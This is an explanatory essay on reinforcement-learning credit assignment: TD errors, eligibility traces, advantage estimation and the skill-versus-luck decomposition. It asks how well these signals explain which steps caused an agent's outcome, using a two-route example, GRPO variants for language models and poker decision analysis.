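# Using reinforcement learning credit assignment to explain which steps caused an agent's outcome

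## Credit for learning and causes of an outcome

Reinforcement learning methods train a program by trial and error. The program, or agent, observes the state of its environment, takes an action, receives a numerical reward, and repeats this until the task ends. Engineers have used these methods to train robots, programs that play chess and Go, and language models that write code. In many of these tasks, the agent is rewarded only at the end. A chess program may make forty moves before it receives a single number for the win or loss.

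Training therefore needs a way to divide the result among the moves that led to it, so that good moves become more likely and bad ones less likely. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. Methods for solving it give each step a number, called a credit signal, and use that number to update the agent. These numbers might also help explain the outcome. If training gives move 31 a large positive number and move 32 a number near zero, then perhaps a person can learn why the program won by looking at those numbers. Ferret (2022) argues for this use in *On Actions that Matter*. Complex tasks can take thousands of decisions, and Ferret argues that an analyst should look at the critical ones first and that explicit credit would help find them. Ferret also argues that credit assignment and explainability can share some tools, since both require an estimate of how much an action matters.

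The learning question is how the agent's behaviour should change in light of a finished episode, meaning one complete run of the agent. The attribution question is which steps in that episode caused its outcome. The two questions can have opposite answers for the same step, although much of the literature treats them as one.

Ferret describes an agent that can pick up a key and use it to open a door. The reward behind the door is random and negative on average, so the best policy is to leave the door shut. Suppose the agent takes the key anyway, opens the door and happens to get a positive reward. Taking the key was responsible for the good outcome, because the agent could not have opened the door without it, yet the agent should not take the key more often. In Ferret's view, credit assignment should identify the responsible action, and the learning algorithm should separately determine whether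 to reinforce it.

### The quantities behind a credit signal

Five quantities appear in nearly every method. Their definitions here follow *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023), with slightly simpler notation.

- The policy, π(a|s), is the rule that gives the probability of each action a in each state s.
- The return, Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …, is the total reward from step t to the end of the episode. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 1 there is no discounting.
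- The value, V(s) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s], is the return to expect from state s when the agent follows its policy. The E stands for an average over all the ways the episode could go on from there.
- The action value, Q(s,a) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s, aₜ = a], is the return to expect if the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards.
- The advantage, A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s), is how much better an action is than the policy's average choice in that state.

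The policy gradient, a standard training rule, shows which properties such numbers need for learning. It moves the policy in the direction E[A(s,a) ∇log π(a|s)]. The second factor, ∇log π(a|s), is the adjustment that would make action a more likely in state s. The advantage, A(s,a), determines the size of the adjustment and whether it is reversed. E is again an average, here over the states and actions that the agent meets across many episodes. Each step in an episode contributes one sample to this average.

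This leaves a lot of freedom in the individual numbers. In practice, a trainer often starts from the return and subtracts a baseline. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) notes that the baseline leaves the average update unbiased as long as it depends only on the state. This is because the probabilities of the actions in a state always sum to 1, so a push that is the same for every action cancels out on average. Suppose the reward for winning a game is 1. A trainer could credit every step of a won game with 1, subtract a baseline of 0.5 and credit each step with 0.5, or subtract 100 and credit each step with −99. All three schemes move the policy in the same direction on average, although the last would be far too noisy. But they assign different credit to the same steps of the same win, so they can't all be correct explanations of why the agent won.

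Learning can also succeed when particular steps are given the wrong credit. *Towards Causal Credit Assignment* (Schubert, 2022) considers tasks that demand precise behaviour, where one wrong action ruins the result. The usual methods then give negative credit to all the correct actions that came before the mistake. Schubert treats this as a problem because it slows learning. That is the right view if the aim is a better policy, since other episodes in which those actions led to success can make up for the error. But someone who uses the credit to explain a single failed episode doesn't have that correction, and will see all those correct actions blamed for the failure.

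### What the field means by credit

In 1961, Marvin Minsky asked how to divide the credit for a success, such as winning a game of chess, among the vast number of internal decisions behind it. The crudest method is to split the credit equally, so that in a task with a million decisions each gets a millionth. Minsky thought this would work only where the decisions are nearly independent of one another, and that machines whose decisions are nearly independent are correspondingly weak at solving problems. Friedberg had built a program to write small computer programs by reinforcing the individual instructions that appeared in successful ones, and it took about a thousand times longer than pure chance would have. Minsky thought it failed because it rewarded instructions one at a time, when the credit for a working program belongs to groups of instructions.

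Minsky wanted machines that learn, but his wording ("credit for the success") sounds like attribution, and the ambiguity has lasted. Pignatelli and colleagues collected six later paraphrases of the problem and reasonably see in them agreement on an informal notion of credit. But some of the paraphrases concern an action's influence on future rewards, which is roughly the learning question, while others concern how much past actions contributed to an outcome that has already occurred, which is roughly the attribution question.

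There is no agreed formal definition of credit. Pignatelli and colleagues observe that many papers use the influence of an action as a measure of credit while "the term is not formally defined", and they decline to give a definitive answer of their own. They instead offer a common form, in which an assignment function takes a context (usually the state), an action and a goal, and returns a number for the influence of that action on that goal. The credit assignment problem is then to learn the chosen assignment function from experience. This form is useful for comparing methods but not for deciding which function is the right one, and the survey compares ten kinds. Pignatelli and colleagues consider only two of the ten causal in character. One compares whole distributions of returns instead of averages, and the other tries to separate the effect of an action from luck. They add that even the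 second falls short of a satisfactory measure of causal influence in a stricter sense.

They do firmly distinguish between a good action and one that deserves credit. In their example, an agent's first action alone determines the result of the episode. Every later action is optimal because none can lower the return, but none of them contributes to the result.

Without an agreed definition of credit, researchers have no standard quantity to check their methods against, so most studies report the returns that the trained agent achieves. Pignatelli and colleagues warn that higher returns can also come from better exploration, better optimisation or luck, though a careful comparison that varies only the credit method can rule much of this out. A year earlier, Ferret knew of no published method for establishing the true credit in an episode, and proposed one based on simulation. So when a paper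 shows that its credit signal beats the alternatives, this is usually evidence that the signal helps agents learn, but it may be very weak evidence about which steps caused an outcome.

### Average effects and effects in one episode

Statisticians distinguish the two sides of this divide as the effects of causes and the causes of effects. Dawid and Musio (2021), in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, discuss a lawsuit in which more than three thousand women claimed that the cholesterol drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. To win, they had to show that Lipitor can cause diabetes and that it did so in their own cases. The court was willing to consider the general claim for the highest dose, 80 mg, but found no proof of the specific claim in the two test cases the plaintiffs had put forward.

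Before one of the women, called Juanita in the article, starts taking Lipitor, she needs to compare her risk of diabetes with the drug and without it. Good data on similar patients can supply both probabilities. After three years on the drug, she has diabetes and wants to know whether Lipitor caused it. She knows that she took the drug and fell ill, so only the relation between the two is uncertain. Dawid and Musio argue that counterfactuals, statements about what would have happened otherwise, are unnecessary for Juanita's decision but indispensable for determining whether the drug caused her diabetes. Changing a policy is like making her decision, while explaining a finished episode is like determining the cause of her illness.

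An action's average effect can be zero when its counterfactual effect in a particular case is not, and vice versa. *Skill or Luck?* (2024) opens with two people who each pick numbers for a fair lottery, and one of them wins a million dollars. The choice of numbers doesn't change a player's expected winnings, so its average effect is zero. But the winner would not have won the million with the loser's numbers, so the counterfactual effect of the choice in this draw is the whole prize. Conversely, wearing a seat belt lowers the average harm of driving but changes nothing on a trip without an accident.

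The sources seem to disagree about whether the advantage is causal. *Skill or Luck?* builds on earlier work that treats the advantage as the causal effect of an action on the return. Pignatelli and colleagues describe action values as a measure of statistical correlation and do not mark the advantage as causal. An argument in Ferret's thesis mostly settles the question in favour of the causal reading. The policy picks an action using only the state and some independent randomness. Once the state is known, nothing else influences both the action and the outcome, so the average return in episodes where the agent happened to take action a equals the average return if it had been forced to take a. (This fails if the agent acts on information that is missing from the state.) The advantage is a causal effect, but one averaged over every way the episode might have continued. It depends on the state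 and action but not on the outcome, so the same move in the same position has the same advantage whether the agent goes on to win or lose the game.

To define an effect in one particular episode, one needs a structural causal model. This is a set of equations, one for each variable:

Xᵢ = fᵢ(Paᵢ, Uᵢ)

Paᵢ stands for the direct causes of the variable Xᵢ, and Uᵢ is background noise, which covers everything else that affects Xᵢ. Li and colleagues write an agent and its environment in this form. The action is a function of the current state and a noise term. The next state and the reward are each functions of the current state, the action and a noise term. All the randomness in the episode comes from the noise terms, so fixing them determines everything else.

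To compute a counterfactual, one then infers which noise values fit what happened, replaces the action at one step, and recomputes the episode with the same noise. The counterfactual effect of the step is the difference between the actual return and the recomputed one. Keeping the same noise is essential. Ferret illustrates this with a task in which an agent collects apples and may also take a key for later use. If one reruns the episode without the key and with fresh noise, the agent may happen to find more apples, and taking the key will look like a mistake. With the noise held fixed, the difference between the two runs comes from the key alone.

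This method requires a simulator that can return to any state and control over its randomness, which Ferret concedes is often unrealistic. Even in principle, data on how often things happen do not fully determine the equations, so two models can give the same value for every probability and still differ on what would have happened otherwise. Dawid and Musio think that extra knowledge of the problem can reduce this arbitrariness but generally can't remove it.

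### The two-route example

A three-step version of a problem that Li and colleagues call SkillLuck is enough to show all of this, and it can serve as a test case for any credit signal.

At step 1 the agent picks route A or route B. Its action at step 2 has no effect. At step 3 it chooses action 1 or action 0. On route A, action 1 wins and action 0 loses. On route B, a coin toss decides the result whatever the agent does, with heads for a win and tails for a loss. A win gives a reward of 1 at the end, a loss gives 0, and there is no discounting. The policy is uniform, so the agent picks each available action with probability one half. On both routes, V equals the agent's chance of winning, which is 0.5 at every point before it acts at step 3.

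"Whatever the agent does" could mean that both actions on route B share one coin toss or that each action has its own. The two-route example uses a shared toss. The probabilities are the same either way, so no amount of watching the agent could distinguish the two versions, but their counterfactuals differ. With a shared toss, an agent that played 1 and won on heads would also have won by playing 0. With separate tosses, playing 0 would have meant a new toss that might have come up tails, so a pointless action would look as if it had mattered. Li and colleagues instead simulate counterfactuals by redrawing the noise wherever the state or the action departs from the real episode.

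The three episodes that matter are an earned win, in which the agent takes route A and then plays 1; a lucky win, in which it takes route B and the coin lands heads; and a loss, in which it takes route A and then plays 0. A reader would want an explanation to report the following for each step.

| Episode | Return | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earned win (A, then 1) | 1 | Led to the route where the agent's own choice counts | No effect | Decisive: action 0 would have lost |
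| Lucky win (B, coin heads) | 1 | Left the result to the coin | No effect | No effect: the coin produced the win |
| Loss (A, then 0) | 0 | Led to the route where the agent's own choice counts; no mistake in itself | No effect | Decisive: action 1 would have won |

Step 2 should get no credit, however close it comes to the reward. The two wins must get different credit at step 3, because they end in the same reward but only one of them depended on what the agent did there. In the loss, step 3 should get the blame. Assigning some of that blame to the earlier choice of route would repeat the unfairness that Schubert describes.

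Step 1 is harder to judge. Li and colleagues hold that the choice of route deserves more credit in the earned win than in the lucky one, and by their standard none of the prominent existing methods gets SkillLuck fully right. Their view is intuitive, because going to A and then playing 1 looks like one piece of competent play. But the difference disappears if only step 1 is changed. In the earned win, taking route B would have led to a coin toss that never happened, with an even chance of winning. In the lucky win, taking route A would have led to a choice at step 3 that the agent never faced, and under a uniform policy that also gives an even chance. Giving step 1 more credit in the earned win therefore means giving it a share of the credit for what step 3 achieved. Formal definitions of actual cause and of responsibility are partly meant to settle how to share credit in such cases, and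 they don't all agree. So treating step 1 alike in both wins may be reasonable, unlike giving step 3 credit in the lucky win.

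## Eligibility traces and temporal-difference errors

In the two-route example, the agent gets no reward until it has acted at step 3. One way to credit the earlier steps is to wait for the result and compare it with what the agent expected at each step. Temporal-difference learning instead compares each expectation with the next one. Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, gives the example of a forecaster who predicts every day whether it will rain on Saturday. If the forecast is 50% on Monday and 75% on Tuesday, a temporal-difference method immediately raises its forecast for days like Monday. A conventional method would wait until Saturday and lower the forecast if Saturday was dry.

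For an agent, the corresponding quantity is the temporal-difference error, or TD error:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

The temporal-difference error at step t is the reward at that step, plus the discounted value of the next state, minus the value of the current state. A positive error means the step went better than V predicted. In practice, V is a learned estimate that starts out wrong and improves with training. In the two-route example, the correct V is 0.5 until the agent acts at step 3. With that V, the first two errors are 0, and the third is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 after a win or 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 after a loss.

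The simplest method, TD(0), uses each error to correct only the state the agent has just left, so a result is slow to affect the estimates for earlier states. If every estimate starts at 0 and a program repeatedly plays the same forty winning moves, TD(0) first corrects the estimate for the opening position in the fortieth game.

### How a trace spreads one error over many steps

An eligibility trace removes this delay. Every state s has a trace e(s), which starts the episode at 0. At each step the program updates all the traces and then all the values:

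e(s) ← γλe(s) + 1[s visited]

V(s) ← V(s) + αδe(s)

The term 1[s visited] is 1 for the current state and 0 for every other state, and α sets the size of the correction. The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, controls how fast traces fade. A state visited once, k steps ago, has a trace of (γλ)ᵏ, so a single error corrects every earlier state at once, with larger corrections for more recent states. This method is called TD(λ), and setting λ = 0 gives TD(0). With λ = 1 and no discounting, all earlier states get the same correction. In that case, the TD errors from step t to the end add up to the return minus V(sₜ), because the intermediate values cancel.

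*Expected Eligibility Traces* (van Hasselt, Madjiheurem and colleagues, 2020) shows the difference between TD(0) and TD(λ) on a small grid. An agent wanders from the top left corner to the bottom right, where it gets a reward of 1 with probability 0.2. In the paper's run, the first reward came in the seventh episode. TD(0) then corrected the value estimate for only the last square, while TD(λ) corrected the estimates along the whole path of that episode.

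Sutton chose exponential fading for practical reasons, not as a hypothesis about which steps cause outcomes. He wrote that other weightings might suit particular applications, but that this one is easy to compute as the episode unfolds, from the previous trace and the current state alone.

### Replacing and expected traces

The trace above is an accumulating trace, which grows each time the agent returns to a state. If an agent stays in one state for three steps and γλ = 0.5, that state's trace rises from 1 to 1.5 and then to 1.75. An agent can therefore build up credit for a state by staying there. A replacing trace resets to 1 on each visit. Singh and Sutton (1996) showed in *Reinforcement Learning with Replacing Eligibility Traces* that the accumulating trace corresponds to a biased estimate of the values and the replacing trace to an unbiased one. *True Online Temporal-Difference Learning*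 (2015) later described methods that make the choice between them unnecessary. The choice makes no difference in the two-route example because no state occurs twice in an episode.

Expected traces are a larger change. Suppose an agent picks up a key, opens a door and finds an unexpected reward. An ordinary trace credits the path the agent took, including the key. It gives nothing to a spare key or another entrance that would have led to the same place. Van Hasselt and colleagues replace the trace of the current episode with an average over the ways the agent tends to arrive at the current state:

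z(s) = E[eₜ | sₜ = s]

The program learns the average trace, z(s), from past episodes and corrects the values by αδz(s). The average correction provably stays the same, and its variance is no higher, provided the state contains everything relevant to the future. In one test, the agent entered one of up to 128 parallel corridors at random, all leading to the same final state. TD(λ)'s prediction errors grew quickly with the number of corridors, while the new method's grew more slowly.

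Van Hasselt and colleagues call this counterfactual credit, but the word has a weaker meaning here than in a structural causal model. An expected trace averages over histories that could have led to the current state, and doesn't recompute this episode with a different action. Suppose the traces in the two-route example record actions as well as states. Step 2 has no effect, and on arrival at step 3 the expected trace gives its two possible actions equal weight. The weights are equal only because the policy is uniform. If the policy took one of these actions 90% of the time, that action would get nine times the credit of the other, even though neither would have any effect.

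### Generalized advantage estimation

TD(λ) corrects values, whereas a policy gradient needs credit for actions. The usual way to get it from TD errors is generalized advantage estimation, which Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, define as:

Âₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

The advantage estimate Â averages estimates that look one step ahead, two steps ahead and so on before relying on V for the rest. It has the same decay as an eligibility trace. A trace distributes each error over the steps before it, while Â adds up the errors after each step. In both, the error at step 3 reaches step 1 with weight (γλ)². Parthasarathi, Reymond and colleagues (2025) prove the equivalence for the policy gradient in *GRPO-λ*, so anything true of one as an explanation is true of the other.

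Here is the credit for the two-route example, with γ = 1. The two wins share a column because their numbers are identical.

| Value function | λ | Earned win and lucky win (steps 1, 2, 3) | Loss (steps 1, 2, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | 0, 0, 0.5 | 0, 0, −0.5 |
| Correct | 0.5 | 0.125, 0.25, 0.5 | −0.125, −0.25, −0.5 |
| Correct | 1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 |
| Untrained (0 everywhere) | 0.5 | 0.25, 0.5, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |

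At λ = 0.5, the irrelevant step 2 gets half as much credit as step 3 and twice as much as step 1. Step 3 gets the same credit in the lucky win as in the earned win. Schulman and colleagues found that training usually worked best with λ between 0.9 and 0.99. At λ = 0.95, a win would give steps 1, 2 and 3 credit of 0.45, 0.475 and 0.5, so the irrelevant step would get almost as much credit as the last one.

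These numbers combine three kinds of information. The weights (γλ)ᵏ reflect only recency. The trainer fixes them before the episode begins, so at λ = 0.5 the credit for a win is split 1 : 2 : 4 under both value functions.

The TD error at step 3 doubles from 0.5 to 1 because the value function is untrained. If b(s) is the amount by which the learned value of s exceeds the correct one, then the computed TD error equals the correct TD error plus γb(s') − b(s). With an untrained value function, b is −0.5 before step 3 and 0 after the end, which adds 0.5 to the last error. In the loss, the agent expected nothing and got nothing, so every TD error is 0 and no step gets any blame. A half-trained value function can mislead more. If the agent is on route A and V is correct except in the state before step 3, where it is 0.9, then in the earned win the error is 0.4 at step 2 and only 0.1 at step 3.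 Step 2 gets more credit than step 3 even though it is irrelevant to the outcome, and this happens even with λ = 0.

Only the correct TD error reflects the environment and the agent's policy. It shows when the expected return changed and by how much. An analyst can remove the recency weights by looking at the individual errors, and can check V against the average return from the same states. This would correctly show that steps 1 and 2 caused no sudden change in the expected return. It would not distinguish the earned win from the lucky one, because V averages over both the agent's choices and the coin. Separating the effects of choice and chance also requires the action value Q.

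### When recency is a fair guide to cause

Schubert calls time an "imperfect proxy for relevance" and gives the example of a sequence in which every action is strictly necessary, so all should get equal credit. With an untrained value function and λ = 0.5, the last of ten such actions gets 512 times as much credit as the first.

Training the value function doesn't fully solve this. In a game where the agent opens a lock with three dials, it sets each dial at random to one of two positions and wins only if all three are right. Its chance of winning is 1/8 at the start, and rises to 1/4, 1/2 and 1 as it gets each dial right. The correct TD errors are therefore 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5. The two-route example gives the same numbers at λ = 0.5, but here λ is 0 and a mistake at any step would have lost the game. Someone who saw only the credit could not tell whether every step was necessary or the second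 step did nothing.

Recency does less damage, however, when V is accurate, because credit decays backward from the moment when expectations changed, which may come long before the end of the episode. In the example from Pignatelli and colleagues where the first action alone decides the result, a correct V jumps from 0.5 to 1 right after that action. All later errors are 0, so the first action gets all the credit at any λ. If V is untrained and the episode lasts ten steps, the only error comes at the end, and at λ = 0.5 the first action gets a credit of about 0.002 while the last gets 1.

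Schulman and colleagues state more exactly when fading is harmless. They define the response of an action as the difference it makes to the expected reward 0, 1, 2 or more steps later. Fading is harmless if this response dies out within about 1/(1 − γλ) steps. For a simulated walking robot, the best settings included γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.96, which gives about 20 steps, or a fifth of a second of simulated time. Such a short window can be enough for learning to walk because a good value function shortens the response. Its estimate, V, changes as soon as a distant consequence becomes predictable.

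Recency is a reasonable guide to what caused an outcome when actions have brief effects and little happens between a cause and its result, as when a robot loses its balance. It can suggest which part of an episode to examine first, but it is a poor way to rank the steps within that part. It also fails when an agent picks up a key early and uses it much later.

### Selective traces in language models

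A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token counts as a step. In training on mathematics, the model usually gets a single reward, when a program checks its final answer. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,547 papers on long tasks for language-model agents and finds that rewards based only on the outcome become less informative as tasks get longer.

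Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular training method, gives every token in an answer the same credit. It samples several answers to the same question, then calculates each answer's credit by subtracting the group's mean reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In the two-route example, if a group had equal numbers of wins and losses, every step of a win would get a credit of 1 and every step of a loss would get −1.

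Parthasarathi and colleagues add a trace to GRPO. Since GRPO has no value function, it has no separate TD error for each token, so they use the answer's overall score as δ at every token. Each token then gets a share of the score from itself and from every token after it, so earlier tokens get more credit even though the trace favours recent steps. For a win in the two-route example with λ = 0.5, the three steps get 1.75, 1.5 and 1, before any clipping of large updates.

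GRPO-λ's reported gains over GRPO average more than 3 points on mathematics benchmarks. A variant whose trace weights the start of an answer as heavily as its most recent tokens also beat GRPO. If such different weightings all help, the gains are weak evidence that any of them finds the tokens responsible for a correct answer. In *Selective Successor Eligibility Traces for RLVR*, Mou, Chen and colleagues (2026) found no overall advantage for GRPO-λ over GRPO in their own comparison, although GRPO-λ's answers became shorter more quickly.

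Mou and colleagues propose a trace that carries credit back only to selected tokens:

eₜ = ωₜ∇ₜ + γλeₜ₋₁

Here ∇ₜ is the adjustment that would make token t more likely, and ωₜ is 1 for selected tokens and 0 for the rest. Every token keeps its own direct credit, and the selected ones also get a fading share of the credit from later tokens. The method selects the 20% of tokens in each answer with the highest entropy, where the model was least certain what to write next. The idea is that the reasoning could go in different directions at these tokens.

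On a model with 4 billion parameters, the selective trace raised the average share of problems solved at least once in sixteen attempts to 64.66%, 6.17 percentage points above GRPO. Selecting tokens at random achieved about two fifths of that improvement, reaching 61.06%. The choice of tokens evidently helps, but much of the gain doesn't depend on it. On an 8-billion-parameter model, the selective trace was better than GRPO on average but about 11 points worse on one of the three benchmarks.

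High entropy shows that the model could easily have written something else, but it doesn't show that the alternative would have changed the result. Under the uniform policy of the two-route example, all three steps have the same entropy, so this criterion can't single out the irrelevant step 2 or the pointless choice at step 3 on route B. *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* goes against the causal reading more directly, because its method gives less credit to tokens with high counterfactual sensitivity and trains better than GRPO across several model sizes.

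## Advantage estimates and the separation of skill from luck

The TD error measures the change in expected return caused by the agent's action and chance together, so it can be the same for an earned win and a lucky one. The advantage measures only the change due to the action, by comparing the expected return before the agent acts with the expected return after it acts but before the chance outcome is determined. Subtracting the advantage from the TD error gives the part due to luck.

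### Estimating advantages directly

Most methods, including generalized advantage estimation, get the advantage from a learned value function. *Direct Advantage Estimation* (Pan, Gürtler and colleagues, 2021) argues that this makes the problem harder than it needs to be. In its example, an agent moves through a chain of states and chooses up or down in each. Up earns a reward of 1, down earns 0, and the next state is the same either way. Each action affects only its own reward, but its action value also includes all later rewards, so it shifts whenever the policy changes later in the chain. Those later rewards cancel in the advantage, which is 1 − π(up|s) for up and −π(up|s) for down, whatever the agent does afterwards.

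Pan and colleagues define the causal effect of an action as the expected return after it minus the expected return when the agent acts as it normally does. "Normally" means according to the policy, which serves here as the baseline policy, the behaviour against which the action is compared. It follows that the advantages in any state average to zero under that policy:

Σₐ π(a|s) A(s,a) = 0

Direct Advantage Estimation turns this property into a constraint. A neural network produces a number for each action, and the program subtracts the policy's average of those numbers, so that the resulting estimates Â always average to zero. Training then adjusts the network to minimise

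E[(G − Σₜ γᵗ Â(sₜ,aₜ))²]

Without the constraint, the program could reduce this error to zero by setting each Â equal to the reward at that step, which would give all the credit to the step where the reward happened to arrive. With the constraint, Pan and colleagues prove that minimizing the error gives the true advantage for every state and action the agent can reach. They describe the method as learning to distribute the return instead of predicting it.

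They also show that a program cannot use a temporal-difference method to work out one step's advantage from the next step's. If only one action is available in the next state, that action's advantage is zero however large the reward that follows, so the advantage carries no information about that reward.

On a chain of 128 states, where the true advantages are known, the direct estimates came close to them. Generalized advantage estimation improved the policy faster at first, but its estimates stayed far from the true values for much of training. With the standard network, the direct method reached higher final scores in 30 of 49 Atari games and lower ones in 11. For explaining outcomes, the chain is better evidence than the Atari scores because the estimates can be checked against the true advantages. But it is also about the easiest possible case, since every action takes effect immediately.

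### The skill and luck identity

*Direct Advantage Estimation* leaves chance events in the environment out of its sum. *Skill or Luck?* adds them, and the derivation takes only a few lines. With the correct V, the advantage is

A(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[V(s′)|s,a] − V(s)

where E averages over the next states s′ that could follow the action. The TD error is the same, except that it uses the value of the next state that actually occurred instead of the average. Subtracting the advantage from it leaves γB, where

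B(sₜ,aₜ,sₜ₊₁) = V(sₜ₊₁) − E[V(s′)|sₜ,aₜ]

B measures how much better the actual next state was than the average next state after that action. *Skill or Luck?* interprets B as the advantage of an imagined second player, called nature, who sees the state and the agent's action and then picks the next state. B averages to zero over the possible next states, just as A averages to zero over the possible actions.

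The last step is to multiply each TD error by γᵗ and add them up over the episode. The intermediate values cancel again, which leaves G − V(s₀). Writing each TD error as A + γB gives

G = V(s₀) + Σₜ γᵗA(sₜ,aₜ) + Σₜ γᵗ⁺¹B(sₜ,aₜ,sₜ₊₁)

In every episode, the return is exactly the sum of the return the agent could expect at the start, the effect of its actions (skill), and the effect of chance (luck).

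In this setup the state and action determine the reward, so chance can only work through the next state. For the two-route example, that means treating the coin as sending the agent to a heads state, which then pays 1, or a tails state, which pays 0. Under the uniform policy and with no discounting, the identity gives:

| Episode | Expected at start | Advantage at steps 1, 2, 3 | Luck | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
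| Earned win | 0.5 | 0, 0, 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Lucky win | 0.5 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Loss | 0.5 | 0, 0, −0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Step 2 gets no credit, step 3 gets credit only when it mattered, and the coin gets the credit for the lucky win. This is a clear improvement on eligibility traces, but the choice of route gets no credit in either win, which would still not satisfy Li and colleagues.

But the advantage is still an average, so every number in the table would be the same if each action on route B had its own coin toss.

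"Skill" is also broader here than in ordinary speech because it includes the agent's own randomness. When a language model writes an answer without using any tools, the next state is the text so far plus the new token, so B is zero throughout and the whole difference between a good answer and a bad one counts as skill. If the model happens to draw an improbable token that ruins a proof, the analysis attributes the failure to that token.

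### Learning the luck term

In most tasks the transition probabilities are unknown, so a program has to learn B from experience. *Skill or Luck?* fits estimates of V, A and B together so that they add up to the observed returns. Making B average to zero is difficult because it requires a sum over every possible next state.

The solution is a conditional variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to summarise what chance did in a transition by one of a small number of codes (16 in these experiments). One part of the network infers the code z from the state, the action and the next state. Another predicts how likely each code is before the next state is known. A third reconstructs the next state from the state, the action and the code, which forces the codes to carry useful information. The program learns a number g(s,a,z) for each code and estimates luck as

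B(s,a,s′) = E[g(s,a,z) | s,a,s′] − E[g(s,a,z) | s,a]

This is the average of g over the codes that fit what happened, minus its average over the codes that were likely beforehand. The result averages to zero only approximately. The autoencoder also increased the time to train one agent from about 2 hours to about 15.

Leaving out B, the luck term, can distort the credit for the agent's own actions. *Skill or Luck?* gives an example in which the agent has a 50% chance of getting to act. When it acts, one action gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0. Suppose an analyst has episodes from an agent that chooses at random, but wants the advantages for a policy that picks the good action 90% of the time. The bad action's true advantage is −0.9, but without B the paper's formula gives about −0.41, less than half the correct size. The error disappears if the episodes come from the policy whose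 advantages the analyst wants.

The experiments used MinAtar, a set of five simplified Atari games, and compared three ways of learning from old episodes. The uncorrected method ignored both A and B, the second included only A, and the full method included both. These are the average scores in the three games with random transitions, when training used stretches of 32 steps:

| Game | Uncorrected | A only | A and B |
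|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 2.0 | 215 | 269 |
| Freeway | 8.2 | 58.8 | 62.9 |
| Seaquest | 4.0 | 822 | 1,225 |

In Breakout, which has deterministic transitions, adding B made no clear difference, as the theory predicts. But it raised scores in Space Invaders, which is also deterministic. *Skill or Luck?* says this is probably because the agent can't see everything relevant in that game, so some events look random to it. An event may therefore count as luck in an explanation only because the recorded state leaves out whatever would have predicted it. The higher scores are only weak evidence that the estimates of luck were right in any particular episode.

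### Deterministic agents and the choice of baseline

Suppose a policy always takes the same action a* in state s. Then π(a*|s) = 1, and the rule that advantages average to zero reduces to A(s,a*) = 0. If the policy is deterministic everywhere, every action the agent takes has an advantage of zero, and the identity becomes

G = V(s₀) + Σₜ γᵗ⁺¹B(sₜ,aₜ,sₜ₊₁)

When an agent acts deterministically, every deviation from the expected return counts as luck. This is a serious limitation because people often run trained agents this way, always taking the action with the highest estimate.

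If an agent always takes route B in the two-route example and the coin lands tails, the decomposition assigns −0.5 to luck and no blame to any step, although the agent could have won for certain by taking route A and playing 1. An agent that always takes route A and plays 0 loses every time, but its expected return is also 0, so its skill and luck terms are both 0.

The same thing happens gradually as a policy improves. Suppose the agent still picks its route at random but has learned to play 1 on route A 99% of the time. In the earned win, the advantage at step 3 drops from 0.5 to 0.01, while the advantage of choosing route A rises from 0 to 0.245. The small advantage at step 3 makes sense for training, since the agent has almost nothing left to learn there, but the episode is the same as before, and playing 0 at that step would still have lost it.

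A different baseline policy solves part of the problem. The identity holds for any episode, whichever policy produced it, so V, A and B can all belong to a policy other than the agent's own. Here are the same three episodes judged against two deterministic baselines:

| Baseline policy | Earned win (steps 1, 2, 3; luck) | Lucky win (steps 1, 2, 3; luck) | Loss (steps 1, 2, 3; luck) |
|---|---|---|---|
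| Always route A, then 1 | 0, 0, 0; 0 | −0.5, 0, 0; 0.5 | 0, 0, −1; 0 |
| Always route A, then 0 | 0, 0, 1; 0 | 0.5, 0, 0; 0.5 | 0, 0, 0; 0 |

The baseline of always taking route A and then playing 1 is the best possible policy. Compared with it, taking route B was a mistake that turned out well because of the coin flip. No action can do better than the best policy, so comparing actions with this baseline can reveal mistakes but never gives them positive credit. Compared with the baseline that always loses, taking route B looks like a good decision. An analyst therefore has to choose a baseline and state it, because "step 1 contributed −0.5" means little without it.

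Estimating the advantages for another baseline also requires sufficiently varied data. *Skill or Luck?* proves that the three terms have a unique solution, assuming that the recorded behaviour could reach every possible transition. A deterministic agent's episodes never include the actions it did not choose, so the analyst needs either more varied episodes or a simulator.

### Luck-adjusted scores in games

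Game analysts have used differences in value to judge individual decisions for decades. In backgammon, they have a strong program play out the position many times after each possible move, then compare each move's average result with that of the best move. Billings and Kan, in *A Tool for the Direct Assessment of Poker Decisions*, describe these roll-outs as the definitive assessment of a backgammon position, and report that Scrabble analysts use the program Maven in a similar way. Chess has no dice, so B is zero and the analysis measures only mistakes. A move that preserves the position's theoretical result loses no value, and a position may have several such moves.

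A good poker player has to bluff sometimes, and how often depends on the opponent, so there is no single best move to use for comparison. Billings and Kan's method, DIVAT, instead compares both players with a simple baseline that bets according to the strength of a hand and never bluffs.

In a worked example of DIVAT, Alfred holds an ace and a king and is ahead of Betty until the last card, which completes her straight. Alfred bets, Betty raises, Alfred calls, and he loses 11 small bets, the unit of stakes in this game. DIVAT still credits Alfred with 1.46 small bets over Betty. He gains 0.21, 0.53 and 0.73 in the first three rounds of betting for getting more money into the pot while he was ahead. The last card costs him 12.73 small bets in expected winnings, which counts as luck. He loses no credit in the final round, because the baseline player would have made the same bet and called the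 same raise. A more refined version, which also simulates future betting, puts his credit at 1.19.

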